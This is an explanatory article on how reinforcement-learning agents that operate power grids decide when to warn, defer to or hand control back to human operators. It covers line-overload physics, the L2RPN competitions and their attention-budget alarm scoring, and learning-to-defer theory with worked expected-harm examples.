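# How AI agents that control power grids and similar systems warn and defer to human operators

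## Control rooms, grid agents and the ways an agent can involve its operator

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the substations where local distribution begins. Engineers in a control room watch it around the clock and step in when part of it comes under strain. Since 2019 a growing number of researchers, some employed by grid companies, have trained computer programs to help with that work. Each program, called an *agent*, observes the grid every few minutes and chooses or proposes a change to it. The *operator* is the person in the control room who is responsible for the grid and can overrule the agent.

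Most developers of grid agents do not want them to run a real grid unsupervised. Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, call it undesirable to make an algorithm responsible for critical infrastructure and consider the necessary dependability out of reach for the foreseeable future. The agent therefore works alongside a human operator. It will eventually meet a situation it cannot handle, and the operator has to find out early enough to act.

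Railways and air traffic control have the same problem. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) compared these two fields with power grids. They found that the decisions are much alike in all three, including the question of whether the person trusts the software, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Power grids are a good field for measuring the problem because they have a public simulator and a series of competitions that use it.

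### What the operator has to prevent

The heat produced in a power line grows with the square of the current, so 10% more current produces 21% more heat. The metal expands as it heats, and the line sags. If it sags far enough, electricity can jump to the ground or to an object below, which is called a flashover. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) attributes the 2003 blackout in North America to a flashover of this kind.

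Each line therefore has a thermal limit. The *line loading*, usually written ρ, is the current on the line divided by that limit. A line at 0.97 is carrying 97% of its limit, and a line above 1 is overloaded.

A power line can usually withstand an overload for a short while. If the overload lasts, the line fails or protection equipment disconnects it, and its power shifts to the remaining lines according to their resistance, which the operator cannot change. This may push another line past its limit, so that it drops out too. Engineers call such a chain of failures a cascade, and it ends in a blackout if nobody stops it.

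(Operators also have to hold the voltage within a set range and keep generation equal to consumption at every moment. In the competitions the simulator takes care of both, so the agents that took part deal almost entirely with line loading.)

Under a requirement called *N-1 security*, the rest of the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Lightning, wind or a spontaneous fault can remove a line without notice, so the operator must prepare beforehand. The European Commission's guideline on electricity transmission system operation defines a separate "alert state" for a grid that is within its limits but would leave the normal state after some foreseeable loss, because the available remedies would not suffice. Every loading on the operator's screen can look acceptable while the grid is in this state.

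Kelly and colleagues list the remedies from the cheapest to the most expensive. The operator can switch a line in or out or split a substation, both of which cost almost nothing. Lines, generators and consumers connect to metal bars inside the substation, called busbars. Splitting the substation means moving some of these connections to a second busbar, which turns one node of the network into two and changes the paths the power takes. Changing how much each generator produces is expensive because it overrides the electricity market's cheapest choice, and disconnecting customers is the last resort.

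The cheap remedies are also too numerous to check exhaustively. Six connections can be divided between a substation's two busbars in 2⁵ = 32 ways, counting mirror images once, and 25 or 26 of these remain after Subramanian and colleagues exclude the unusable ones. For a test grid of 14 substations, they count 112 settings of single substations. A computer can check all of these, but they combine into more than 23 million layouts of the whole grid. A test grid of 36 substations has about 65,000 single actions to choose from, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025).

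Operators instead rely on experience. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers at RTE, the French transmission operator, think of a remedy, test it by hand in a simulation tool, and try another if it does not work, with dozens of screens around them. Switching a line is quick, but starting up a generator can take hours, so operators have to choose some remedies well before the problem appears.

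### What a grid agent does every five minutes

Most of the learned agents are trained by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The agent observes the grid and takes an action, then receives the next observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Over many simulated weeks, training shifts the agent towards actions that lead to a high total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The total matters more than any single reward because an action that relieves a line now can cause trouble two hours later.

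Beginners cannot practise on a real grid, so they need a simulator. RTE started the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019 and built an open-source simulator, Grid2Op, which the competitions have used since 2020. Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps.

The agent that Subramanian and colleagues trained is very simple and fairly typical of its kind. At each step it receives 324 numbers that describe voltages, power flows, the loading of every line, which busbar each connection is on, and how long each line has been overloaded. A small neural network turns these into a probability for each of the 112 substation settings. The reward rises with the spare capacity on the lines and stops if the grid collapses. To mimic a real grid, the simulator disconnects a line immediately if it exceeds 150% of its limit, gives the agent ten minutes to respond to a smaller overload,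 and makes a substation wait 15 minutes between changes of setting.

An agent can test actions in a simulator before choosing one. Van der Sar and colleagues ran a greedy agent, which tries every available action and picks the one with the best simulated result, on a 14-substation grid. It completed every test episode and took about half a second per decision. A trained neural network took about two thousandths of a second per decision but completed only roughly three quarters of the episodes. Trying every action works better on a grid this small, but learned agents are useful for larger grids and longer plans, where an exhaustive search takes too long.

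Both agents did badly in the survey's tests with the *opponent*, the part of the simulator that disconnects lines without notice. Neither finished an episode. The greedy agent survived just under 10% of the time steps and the trained one under 5%. Losing a line probably hurts a toy grid more than a real one, so these figures are poor estimates of how often an agent would fail in practice. They do show the limits of simulating an action before taking it, since a remedy that works in the simulation can still fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) points out that the agent can simulate what its action does to the present state of the grid, but it cannot foresee the next fault, and future production and consumption are uncertain too.

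Most of the time, a grid agent does nothing. Its designers set an *activation threshold*, a loading below which the agent leaves the grid as it is. Subramanian and colleagues set theirs at 0.95, so their agent acts only when the most heavily loaded line exceeds 95% of its limit. Across the agents in the survey, thresholds range from 0.6 to 1.0, with a median of 0.95. High values seem to work best. In the survey's own trials without an opponent, agents trained and tested at a threshold of 0.8 completed 13% of the episodes, compared with 79% at 0.95 and 93% at 0.99. Needless switching disturbs the grid, and an agent that stays inactive when loading is low does not have to learn how to act in those conditions.

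Operators could easily mistake an agent's silence for confidence. The silence means only that no line has reached the agent's threshold, such as 95% or 99%, and doesn't show whether the agent could cope with the next hour. The usual threshold also doesn't test for N-1 security, because it is applied to the grid with all its present lines in place.

### Five forms of involvement

In an invented example, it is five o'clock on a winter afternoon, an hour before the evening peak, and one line is at 97% of its limit. Demand will keep rising for twelve more time steps. No line is overloaded, but if a neighbouring line trips, the power that shifts onto this one may well push it over its limit. An agent with a threshold of 0.99 has not started looking for a remedy. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 has, and it has found a way to split a substation that lowers the line's loading to 90% in simulation.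 How much of the decision should this agent now leave to the operator?

The least an agent can do is put a **confidence figure** beside its proposal. The screen shows the split with "70%" next to it, and the agent carries it out unless the operator objects. The figure is useful only if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the actions marked 70% succeed. Even then, the operator has to look at it and judge whether 70% is good enough an hour before the peak. If the operator is on the phone to a neighbouring control centre, the split goes ahead without anyone having considered the figure.

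To give a **warning**, the agent interrupts the operator to say that it may soon fail, for example that it might not be able to keep a line in service through peak demand. The agent stays in charge unless the operator takes over. *Warning* is the general term, and two competitions tested specific kinds. In the 2021 competition, the agent could raise an *alarm* for a region of the grid. In the 2023 competition, it could raise an *alert* for a line whose loss it expected it could not handle.

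Marot and colleagues call the confidence figure the passive approach and the warning the active one, and note that both use the same underlying information. With the passive approach, the operator must keep reading figures all day to catch the one that matters, in a room that already has too many screens, and people who supervise automation tend to lose track of what it is doing. The active approach removes the need for this constant checking, but somebody has to decide in advance how low the confidence must fall before the agent interrupts, and setting that level too high or too low does harm. Self-driving cars that ask the driver to take the wheel use the active approach.

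The hour's notice in the example leaves time to study other ways of switching. But if the only real remedy is a generator that needs three hours to start, even an accurate warning has come too late.

With **an approval step**, the agent proposes the split, and nothing happens until the operator confirms it. Subramanian and colleagues had this use in mind, and it shaped how they measured success. They ran the agent between 14 and 40 times on each of 1,000 one-week scenarios and counted a scenario as a success if at least one run got through the week. The agent succeeded in 965 scenarios, while an agent that never acts gets through 297. This is a fair test of whether the list of suggestions includes good ones, but it assumes that an operator would pick the right one every time, and no operator took part.

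An approval step covers only what the agent proposes. The agent with the threshold of 0.99 proposes nothing when the line is at 97%, so the operator learns nothing. Approval also takes time, and a busy operator may not approve the remedy before the line goes past 100%. A simple yes-or-no question may also lead operators to approve proposals without checking them, or to reject them all. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a decision-support tool designed to avoid this by showing evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one.

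In a **deferral**, the agent does not act and leaves the decision to the operator. In the example, this would make sense if the agent had found no split that it could rate highly enough. The operator then has to work from experience and the simulation tool, without a proposal. How well this works depends on when the agent defers. At five o'clock, the operator still has an hour to search for a solution. If the agent first tries three remedies of its own and defers at ten to six, the operator takes over an altered grid with ten minutes left. A deferral also needs a warning, because if the operator does not notice it, the effect is the same as if the agent had done nothing.

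In a **fallback**, the agent hands control to a simpler, trusted controller, or the system enters a safe state. In the example, a fixed rule might reduce the output of a generator that feeds the line and raise the output of another elsewhere, which is expensive but predictable. The grid is then stable for the moment, and the operator has to decide what to do next.

Some competition entries contain something close to this. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2020 entry in which a second trained agent stepped in whenever the first had no good proposal. The winner of the 2021 competition had an emergency module that changed generation when switching did not help, and tested line disconnections if the grid was still about to fail. In both cases one piece of software took over from another, without a person. A grid has no safe state like a train's, which can simply stop, because switching off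 the grid causes a blackout. The fallback therefore has to be another controller that keeps the grid running, and that controller can fail as well.

In practice these forms mix. An agent might act alone when its confidence is high, ask for approval when it is moderate and defer to the operator when it is low.

### Silence and needless interruption

An agent can err by not warning its operator before a failure or by interrupting when there is no need. Marot and colleagues considered both errors when they designed the 2021 competition. They feared that too many alarms would spoil the cooperation between operator and agent. But an operator who gets no warning can disengage, and then has to step in without knowing what or where the problem is.

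Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the line in the earlier example reaches 97% on 100 winter evenings, and the agent copes on 95 of them. A cautious warning rule might catch four of the five bad evenings but also go off on 19 of the good ones, so only four of the operator's 23 calls are justified. If the designer changes the rule so that the agent interrupts only when its confidence is very low, the needless calls fall from 19 to five. But the rule now catches only two of the bad evenings, and on the other three the line fails without warning. (These numbers are also made up, but the pattern holds wherever failures are rare.) To reduce both errors, the agent needs a signal that separates the bad evenings from the good ones more sharply.

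At one extreme of this trade-off, the operator must approve every action. The operator sees everything the agent proposes but is interrupted each time, mostly for actions that would have been fine. At the other extreme, the agent only displays a confidence figure in the corner of a screen, which never interrupts the operator but is easy to miss on a busy evening.

The errors also differ in the harm they can do. A needless call takes a few minutes of the operator's time, while silence can leave a city without power. Even so, this doesn't justify calling at the slightest doubt, because an operator who has answered 19 calls for nothing will probably answer the twentieth more slowly. The outcome is then much the same as if the agent had stayed silent.

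## Theory: when handing a decision to a person reduces expected harm

A designer can weigh silence against needless interruption by putting a price on each. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's action fails and *q* the probability that the operator fails on the same decision. Let *L* be the cost of a failure and *c* the cost of interrupting the operator. If the agent acts, the expected cost is pL. If it defers, the operator can still fail, so the expected cost is qL + c. Deferring is cheaper when

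(p − q)L > c.

Suppose a failure causes 1,000 units of harm, an interruption causes 5, and the operator gets 1% of such decisions wrong. The expected harm from deferring is then 10 + 5 = 15 units, so deferring reduces expected harm when the agent's chance of failing is above 1.5%. An agent with a 2% chance of failing should hand the decision over, since acting has an expected harm of 20 units, while an agent with a 1.2% chance should act, since its expected harm is 12.

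This threshold equals q + c/L, so raising the loss L from a failure lowers it, but never below q. If the loss rises from a thousand units to a million, the threshold only drops from 0.015 to 0.010005. Handing the decision to somebody who is more likely to cause a blackout therefore increases expected harm, however bad the blackout would be.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the agent is overconfident and puts its chance of failure at 1% when the true figure is 3%. It acts because it calculates an expected harm of 10 units, less than the 15 from deferring. The true expected harm of acting is 30 units, so each such decision adds 15 units of expected harm. An agent that estimates 20% when the true figure is 40% adds no expected harm, because it would defer at either figure.

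Under this rule, calibration matters only near the threshold. An agent can be well calibrated at 60%, 70% and 80% confidence and still make harmful mistakes at 99%. Calibration is also hardest to check near 99%, because telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes roughly a thousand comparable decisions, however the agent estimates p.

The estimate of q, the operator's chance of failing, can also be wrong. If the operator is tired, or has four minutes to study a problem that needs twenty, q might rise from 1% to 3%. That raises the threshold to 0.035, so the agent with a 2% chance of failing should now act instead of deferring.

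Changes of this size do occur in skilled work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a program that declines to answer goes back to machines for reading printed characters, which C. K. Chow wrote about in 1957. In 1970 he studied how accuracy improves as a program declines more of its inputs. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the resulting rule: if declining always carries a loss of c and an error carries a loss of 1, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. In the example above, handing over carries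 a loss of 15 units and a failure a loss of 1,000, so the agent should act without handing over only when it is at least 98.5% confident.

Chow's rule assigns the same expected harm to every deferral, so it can choose badly when the operator is much better at some problems than at others. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of failing in each of two situations. One is a familiar overload, which the operator fails to fix 0.5% of the time (q = 0.005). The other is an unusual combination of outages, which the operator fails to fix 8% of the time (q = 0.08). Deferring reduces expected harm from 50 to 10 for the overload but raises it from 50 to 85 for the outages. No threshold on the agent's confidence can separate the two situations, because the confidence is the same in both.

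*Learning to defer* means training a program on a record of the person's own decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compared such a program with one that learned to reject inputs without regard to who would receive them. The program trained on the person's decisions was more accurate at every rate of deferral, and its best versions were more accurate than either the person or a program working alone.

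Mozannar and Sontag gave the method its standard mathematical form. A classifier, which is a program that assigns a label to each input x, learns together with a *rejector* r, which is 1 if the person should decide and 0 otherwise. Training aims to minimise the average over all cases of

(1 − r(x)) × (classifier's error) + r(x) × (person's error),

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The best possible rejector defers whenever the person's chance of being right on x is at least as high as the classifier's. This is the cost rule again with c = 0 (a cost per interruption is easy to add), except that p and q now both depend on the situation.

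A computer cannot easily minimise the number of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag derived a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training example, the program raises its score for the correct answer, and also for "defer" if the person got that example right. They proved that minimising the substitute gives the best possible classifier and rejector, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

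Training both parts together also helps when the model is not very flexible. In a toy example, the data contain a large group of cases that the person always gets right and a smaller group that a simple classifier could learn. A classifier trained alone has to use one straight line for both groups and fits neither. When trained jointly, it leaves the large group to the person and gets the small one right. A grid agent trained this way would focus on the problems that operators find hard, rather than learning to handle every problem only moderately well.

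Reading the resulting scores as probabilities requires care. Under the substitute of Mozannar and Sontag, a person who is right with probability P gets a "defer" score of P/(1 + P). The score is 0.4975 for a person who is right 99% of the time and 0.4949 for one who is right 98% of the time, so a tiny error in the score can double the estimate of q. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) proposes a different loss that gives each answer its own yes-or-no classifier. This loss has the same guarantee and yields a more accurate estimate of the person's chance of being right.

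All of these methods assume that the person stays the same, but Mou and colleagues let q change with time. Their program tracks whether the person's recent answers were correct. In image classification, with simulated people whose accuracy drifted like that of three real annotators, the whole system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary learning to defer. Replaying the three annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although with 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

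Most of the improvement came from the time pattern that the program had learned in training. Withholding all feedback about the person lowered its score by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but, as Mou and colleagues point out, the program receives feedback on the person's accuracy only for cases it defers. A program that rarely defers therefore cannot detect that the person has recovered.

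In a control room, such a rule would give the agent more freedom at five in the morning, when the operator is tired. The expected-harm calculation supports this, but the extra freedom reduces supervision at a time when the agent's estimate of its own reliability might also be wrong. For this reason, Mou and colleagues want experts to keep the power to override the program.

### Waiting can use up the operator's options

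The one-step rule treats each decision as if nothing came after it. In the evening peak example, the agent could hand over at five o'clock, or it could first try its own remedies and hand over at ten to six if they fail. Suppose the operator fails 2% of the time with an hour to work and 15% of the time with ten minutes. Handing over at five gives an expected harm of 20 + 5 = 25. Waiting gives p × (150 + 5), where p is the probability that the agent's remedies fail and the operator has to step in. Handing over at five therefore has the lower expected harm when p is above 0.16.

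Now suppose that the useful generators take half an hour to start, so the operator with ten minutes left fails 60% of the time. Waiting costs 605p, and the agent should hand over at five if p is above 0.04. If the operator can do nothing at all by ten to six, the threshold is 0.025, the same as in the one-step rule. The faster the operator's options run out, the sooner the agent should give up. (Waiting also relies on the agent noticing at ten to six that it has failed.)

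Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turned this comparison into a general method. At each step, their program estimates the long-term results of letting the expert or the agent act now, allowing for later deferrals in both cases. It defers if the expert's result is likely enough to be better by more than the penalty for deferring. It estimates that likelihood by sampling many plausible models of the environment, fitted to records of past cases. They call this *pre-emptive* deferral because the program can hand over the decision while everything still looks fine.

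They tested the pre-emptive program in a small artificial world where state 6 is harmful and the agent's bad choices in states 2, 3 and 4 make state 6 more likely. The program deferred in those earlier states, while a version based only on immediate reward deferred in state 6, after the harm had occurred. The pre-emptive program scored 8.0 while deferring on about half the steps, compared with 5.5 for the expert alone and −1.8 for the agent alone.

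In a diabetes simulator, however, the version that looked only one step ahead did almost as well (36.8 against 36.9), because the effects of treatment show up quickly. Looking further ahead helps more when harm is slow to appear. Grids have both fast problems, such as overloaded lines, and slow ones, such as generators that nobody started in time.

The method needs records of experts working in the environment where the agent will run, and Joshi and colleagues assume that the expert, once called, behaves exactly as in those records. The model therefore accounts for how an operator behaves with ten minutes left to act only if the records include such cases. The "clinician" in the diabetes test was a learned program.

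### Handing control back and forth

The agent also has to take control back at some point, and each handover has a downside. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) adds up three penalties at every step: one for what happens in the environment, one for having the machine or the human in charge, and one for any switch between them. The switching penalty keeps an agent whose p hovers around the threshold from handing control to the operator and taking it back every five minutes.

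Their algorithm starts without knowing how well either party acts and learns from repeated episodes. They prove that its total *regret*, meaning how much worse it performs than the best possible switching rule, grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a finite set of states, repeated independent episodes in the same environment, and a human whose behaviour is not affected by the switching. The experiments simulated obstacle avoidance in a partly automated car.

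On a grid, the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. The bound grows with the number of states, and the average extra loss becomes small only after a number of steps comparable to the square of that number. The 14-substation test grid has more than 23 million layouts, without counting different levels of demand. Squaring that gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, or five billion years of five-minute decisions. A real learner would do far better than this worst case, mainly by treating similar states alike, but the guarantee doesn't cover learners that do so.

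The algorithm also learns by trial and error who can handle which state. These trials are harmless in a simulator, but on a live grid some would cause blackouts.

### Guarantees for an agent that may ask for help

Learning by trial and error usually relies on being able to make up for mistakes later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails when some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it tries one, it risks being stuck with low reward, and if it avoids both, it misses the high reward. It therefore needs help from someone who already knows which action is better.

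An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), works out how much such help can achieve. It studies an agent that can ask a *mentor* what to do at any step. The agent is judged by its probability of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's. It should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks must shrink towards zero.

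Their first theorem shows that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where advice about one region reveals nothing about any other. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most regions, and the small risks accumulate.

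The second theorem is positive but needs more assumptions. It assumes that the mentor answers every question immediately and follows a fixed policy, from a family of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes that if an action is safe in one state, the danger of taking it in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two states, so advice carries over between similar situations. Under these conditions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both go to zero over time.

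In this algorithm, the agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before it takes an action, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with unlimited states and no resets.

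"Over time" can mean very long, though, because the rates depend on how many numbers describe a situation. For n numbers and T steps, Plaut and colleagues bound the questions by roughly T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). A year has 105,120 five-minute steps. If two numbers were enough to describe the grid, the bound would allow questions on about a third of the steps in the first year, leaving out constants and logarithms. The agent trained by Subramanian and colleagues observes 324 numbers, and with n = 324 the bound allows questions on 99% of the steps. (Those 324 numbers rise and fall together, so far fewer would probably do, but nobody has shown how many.)

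The assumption about similar situations also sometimes fits a grid badly. Two observations can be almost identical, differing only in whether one line is in service or whether a loading is just above or just below the level at which protection equipment acts. A remedy that is safe in one can still be dangerous in the other. The theorem holds even if danger rises steeply with the distance between situations, but its guarantee weakens as the rise gets steeper.

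### When one failure makes the next more likely

So far, a past mistake has affected the decision only through the state it left behind. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a direct effect as well, in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents by an amount that fades with time. Under the one-step rule, an error might raise p from 1% to 3%, above the 1.5% threshold, even if the present state looks normal.

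Some evidence for this comes from logs of coding and other office-type agents, where including past incidents improved predictions of the next ones. Yan and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory, and their coding test data contained only 52 incidents. Nobody has yet shown the same for grid agents.

In the model, the human chooses when to take control, when to return it, and how hard to check the work in between. The results depend heavily on the assumptions about this checking. One is that more checking never makes incidents more frequent. In the simulations, the human sets the effort e between 0 and 1, and follow-on incidents are multiplied by 1 − e, so half effort halves them and full effort eliminates them. Checking doesn't change the background rate of incidents or their severity, and the penalty for checking rises with the square of the effort. Another assumption is that the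 human learns of every incident immediately.

Given these assumptions, a program trained to manage the handovers did better than leaving either party in charge throughout. It scored −93.6 when the AI started in control, compared with −98.1 for never handing over, and −94.7 when the human started in control, compared with −96.0 for never handing back. The amount of human control varied with how strongly incidents triggered one another. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time if this effect was half its normal strength and 74% of the time if it was one and a half times as strong as normal.

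These numbers are based on the assumption that checking works as described, so they are not evidence that it does. Yan and colleagues say that real use would require measuring the effect of checking. The supervisor in their model controls only how likely a handover is at each moment, so a handover can come late. The model does not include immediate emergency overrides.

### Twenty false warnings for each true one

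When failures are rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings. A week contains 2,016 five-minute steps. Suppose one of them precedes a failure, and a detector catches 90% of failures and misfires on 1% of safe steps. In an average week it produces 0.9 true warnings and 2,015 × 0.01 = 20.15 false ones. The chance that a failure follows a given warning is 0.9/21.05, or about 4.3%.

Under the cost rule, a detector can be worth having even if at least 19 out of 20 of its warnings are false. With the values used earlier, the 4.3% chance that a warning is correct is well above the 1.5% threshold for deferring. Without warnings, the week's expected loss is 1,000. If the agent defers on every warning, the expected loss falls to roughly 415: 100 from missed failures, about 105 from interruptions, and about 210 from the operator's own errors.

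The advantage disappears if false warnings tire the operator enough to raise q from 1% to 4%. The operator's errors then cause 842 units of harm, and the total comes to about 1,047, more than with no detector. Around 806 of those 842 units come from false warnings, when the operator took over a decision that the agent would have got right. This favors a warning that leaves the agent in charge while the operator looks, because a tired operator then does harm only by intervening wrongly.

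The result also depends on how often failures happen. If they happen once a year instead of once a week, the same detector gives over 1,100 false warnings for each true one. The chance of failure after a warning is then below 0.1%, and deferring no longer reduces expected harm. With the losses assumed here, the break-even point is about one failure every three weeks.

For half of the weekly warnings to be true, the detector could misfire on only one safe step in about 2,240, a rate more than twenty times lower than 1%. But false warnings tend to come in runs. If the detector misfires throughout two heavily loaded hours, the operator might get 20 messages but experience them as one interruption. Counting episodes instead of steps gives a lower count of false warnings, and probably a more realistic one. The 2021 competition accounted for repeated interruptions differently, with an attention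 budget.

### The assumptions in a control room

The rules above need a value for the operator's error rate, q, and a control room produces little data to estimate it from. If q is 1%, it takes a hundred deferrals on average to see one error. At one deferral a week that is about two years, during which the staff, the grid and the agent will all have changed. It is also often unclear whether the operator was right. Learning to defer needs the correct answer for every training case, but several remedies may relieve an overloaded line, and the record shows only the outcome of the one the operator chose.

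Operators also work in shifts, so q depends on who is on duty. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor et al., 2024) describes how to train a program to adapt to people who were not in its training data, which would help with a new shift. The program still needs some examples of the new person's decisions.

The operator is not always free to answer. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody responds in time, and that an unanswered call ends in failure half the time. The chance of failure after a deferral is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, and the threshold for deferring rises from 0.015 to 0.064. If a fallback controller takes over unanswered calls and fails on one in ten of them, the threshold falls to 0.024. Most of the benefit of deferring can therefore depend on what happens when nobody responds.

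Researchers in this area have studied experts' accuracy more than their availability. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues assume that the expert always answers. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) lists recent work on groups of experts that change over time and on training data with missing expert answers. An expert who is on the phone during an emergency is a harder problem than an answer missing from training data.

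The last assumption is that future failures resemble past ones. Mozannar and Sontag draw their training cases from the same distribution that the program will face later. Joshi and colleagues allow the environment to change, but they need records from the changed environment. Plaut and colleagues need no past data, because their agent asks for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. Their approach is the most promising for a grid that keeps gaining new lines and solar farms.

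Deferring only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold fails if a new danger resembles safe conditions. For example, when a faulty sensor reports that a disconnected line is in service, the agent's observation may be close to thousands of safe ones. The agent then estimates a low probability of harm and acts, and no practical threshold would have made it defer. The operator might still catch the error, but only with information that the agent lacks, such as a call from a crew at the line.

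## The 2021 competition: alarms under a limited attention budget

The attention budget comes from *L2RPN with trust*, a competition that RTE and several partners ran in the summer and autumn of 2021 for ICAPS, an academic conference on automated planning. About 100 people took part. Earlier L2RPN competitions had scored agents only on how well they ran the grid. The winners improved from one competition to the next, but Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, still called them far from nearly perfect and expected operators not to trust them to work alone. In the 2021 competition, agents therefore also had to warn the operator before failing. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an imperfect agent could still deserve trust if the operator knew when to take over.

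### A grid that loses a line about once a day

The agents ran a simulated grid of 36 substations. This was one third of the IEEE 118-bus test grid, a standard network engineers use to compare methods. Renewable sources supplied up to 20% of the energy. An agent could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and could also change the generators' output, but it could rearrange only one substation per step.

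A scenario ended as soon as any substation lost part of its consumption. "Failure" in the results can therefore mean anything from one town without power to a blackout of the whole grid. Disconnecting a few customers to save the rest, which a real operator would do as a last resort, also counted as failure.

The opponent could disconnect any of ten lines, but never two at once. In the previous competition, it had attacked exactly once a day, for four hours. The organisers worried that agents would learn this routine instead of how to cope with surprises. They therefore made the timing random, averaging about one attack a day, and let each outage last between two and eight hours. They also made heavily loaded lines more likely targets, because such lines are generally more prone to fail. Every agent faced attacks at the same times and of the same length, though not necessarily on the same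 lines.

The final test had 24 scenarios, each one week (2,016 steps) long. According to CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), the competition page for the league of new entrants, the organisers tested each team's last working entry only once, on private data. This kept teams from adjusting their agents to the test.

The score for each scenario was

0.7 × operating score + 0.3 × alarm score.

The operating score ran from −100 to 100 and rewarded an agent for keeping the grid running cheaply. The alarm score ran from −200 to 100. Because of this wider range, alarms accounted for 90 of the 230 points between the worst and best possible totals, or 39%, even though the alarm score's weight was 30%.

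### Three parts of trust

Marot and colleagues based their account of trust on Charles Green's "Trust Equation", from *The Trusted Advisor*, a book he co-wrote. The equation names reliability, credibility and intimacy as the three things a person needs to see in an adviser. The organisers asked what each would mean for a grid agent and wrote a rule for each.

A *reliable* agent acts consistently in similar situations and recognises the limits of what it can do. The competition measured reliability by how well the agent ran the grid and whether it raised an alarm before failing. It did not test consistency directly, for instance by presenting the same problem twice.

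An agent gains *credibility* by explaining itself. In the competition, agents had to give a very short explanation, stating when the trouble would come and in which of three regions of the grid. Naming a region is a crude explanation, but it at least lets the operator open the right screens.

*Intimacy* refers to how the operator's relationship with the agent develops over time, which depends on whether the agent interrupts about as often as it should. The attention budget represents this part of the relationship.

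The attention budget simplifies the organisers' idea, in which intimacy can grow after a relevant alarm, shrinks after an irrelevant one, and shrinks a lot if the agent fails without warning an operator who had time to listen. Under the competition's rules, every alarm uses the same amount of the budget, and a useful alarm does not add to it. Failing without warning carries a heavy penalty in the score but not in the budget.

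### How the budget and the time window work

The budget can hold at most 3 units. An alarm costs 1 unit, and the budget recovers at 1.5 units a day while the agent raises no alarm. If αₜ is the budget at step t, then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ − 1 after an alarm, and otherwise αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + 1.5/288, up to the maximum of 3,

since a day has 288 steps. An agent needs 16 hours to earn back one alarm and two days to refill an empty budget. It could raise three alarms in ten minutes, but would then have to stay silent until the next day, even if the grid were about to collapse. Starting from a full budget, it could raise at most 13 alarms in a week.

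An alarm counts only if the agent raises it between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure. The organisers assumed that an operator with less than ten minutes could not study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead was not selective enough to be useful. They set the ideal at 35 minutes, long enough for a fairly complex study, and said later competitions might adjust it.

An agent that gets through the week receives 100 points on the alarm score, however many alarms it raised. If it fails without a valid alarm, it receives −200. If it fails after a valid alarm, it receives between 0 and 100 points, depending on how close the alarm was to the ideal time and whether it named the right region. When several alarms fall inside the window, only the highest-scoring one counts.

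### The printed formula and the actual scores

Suppose the grid fails at six in the evening. An alarm at 17:25 that names the right region is ideal and earns 100 points. Now suppose the agent raises its alarm at 17:15, 45 minutes ahead, and names the wrong region. Marot and colleagues print this formula for an alarm m minutes before the failure:

100 × (1 − |35 − m|/25) × F,

where F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. The alarm at 17:15 is ten minutes from the ideal, so it should earn 100 × (1 − 10/25) × 0.67, or about 40 points.

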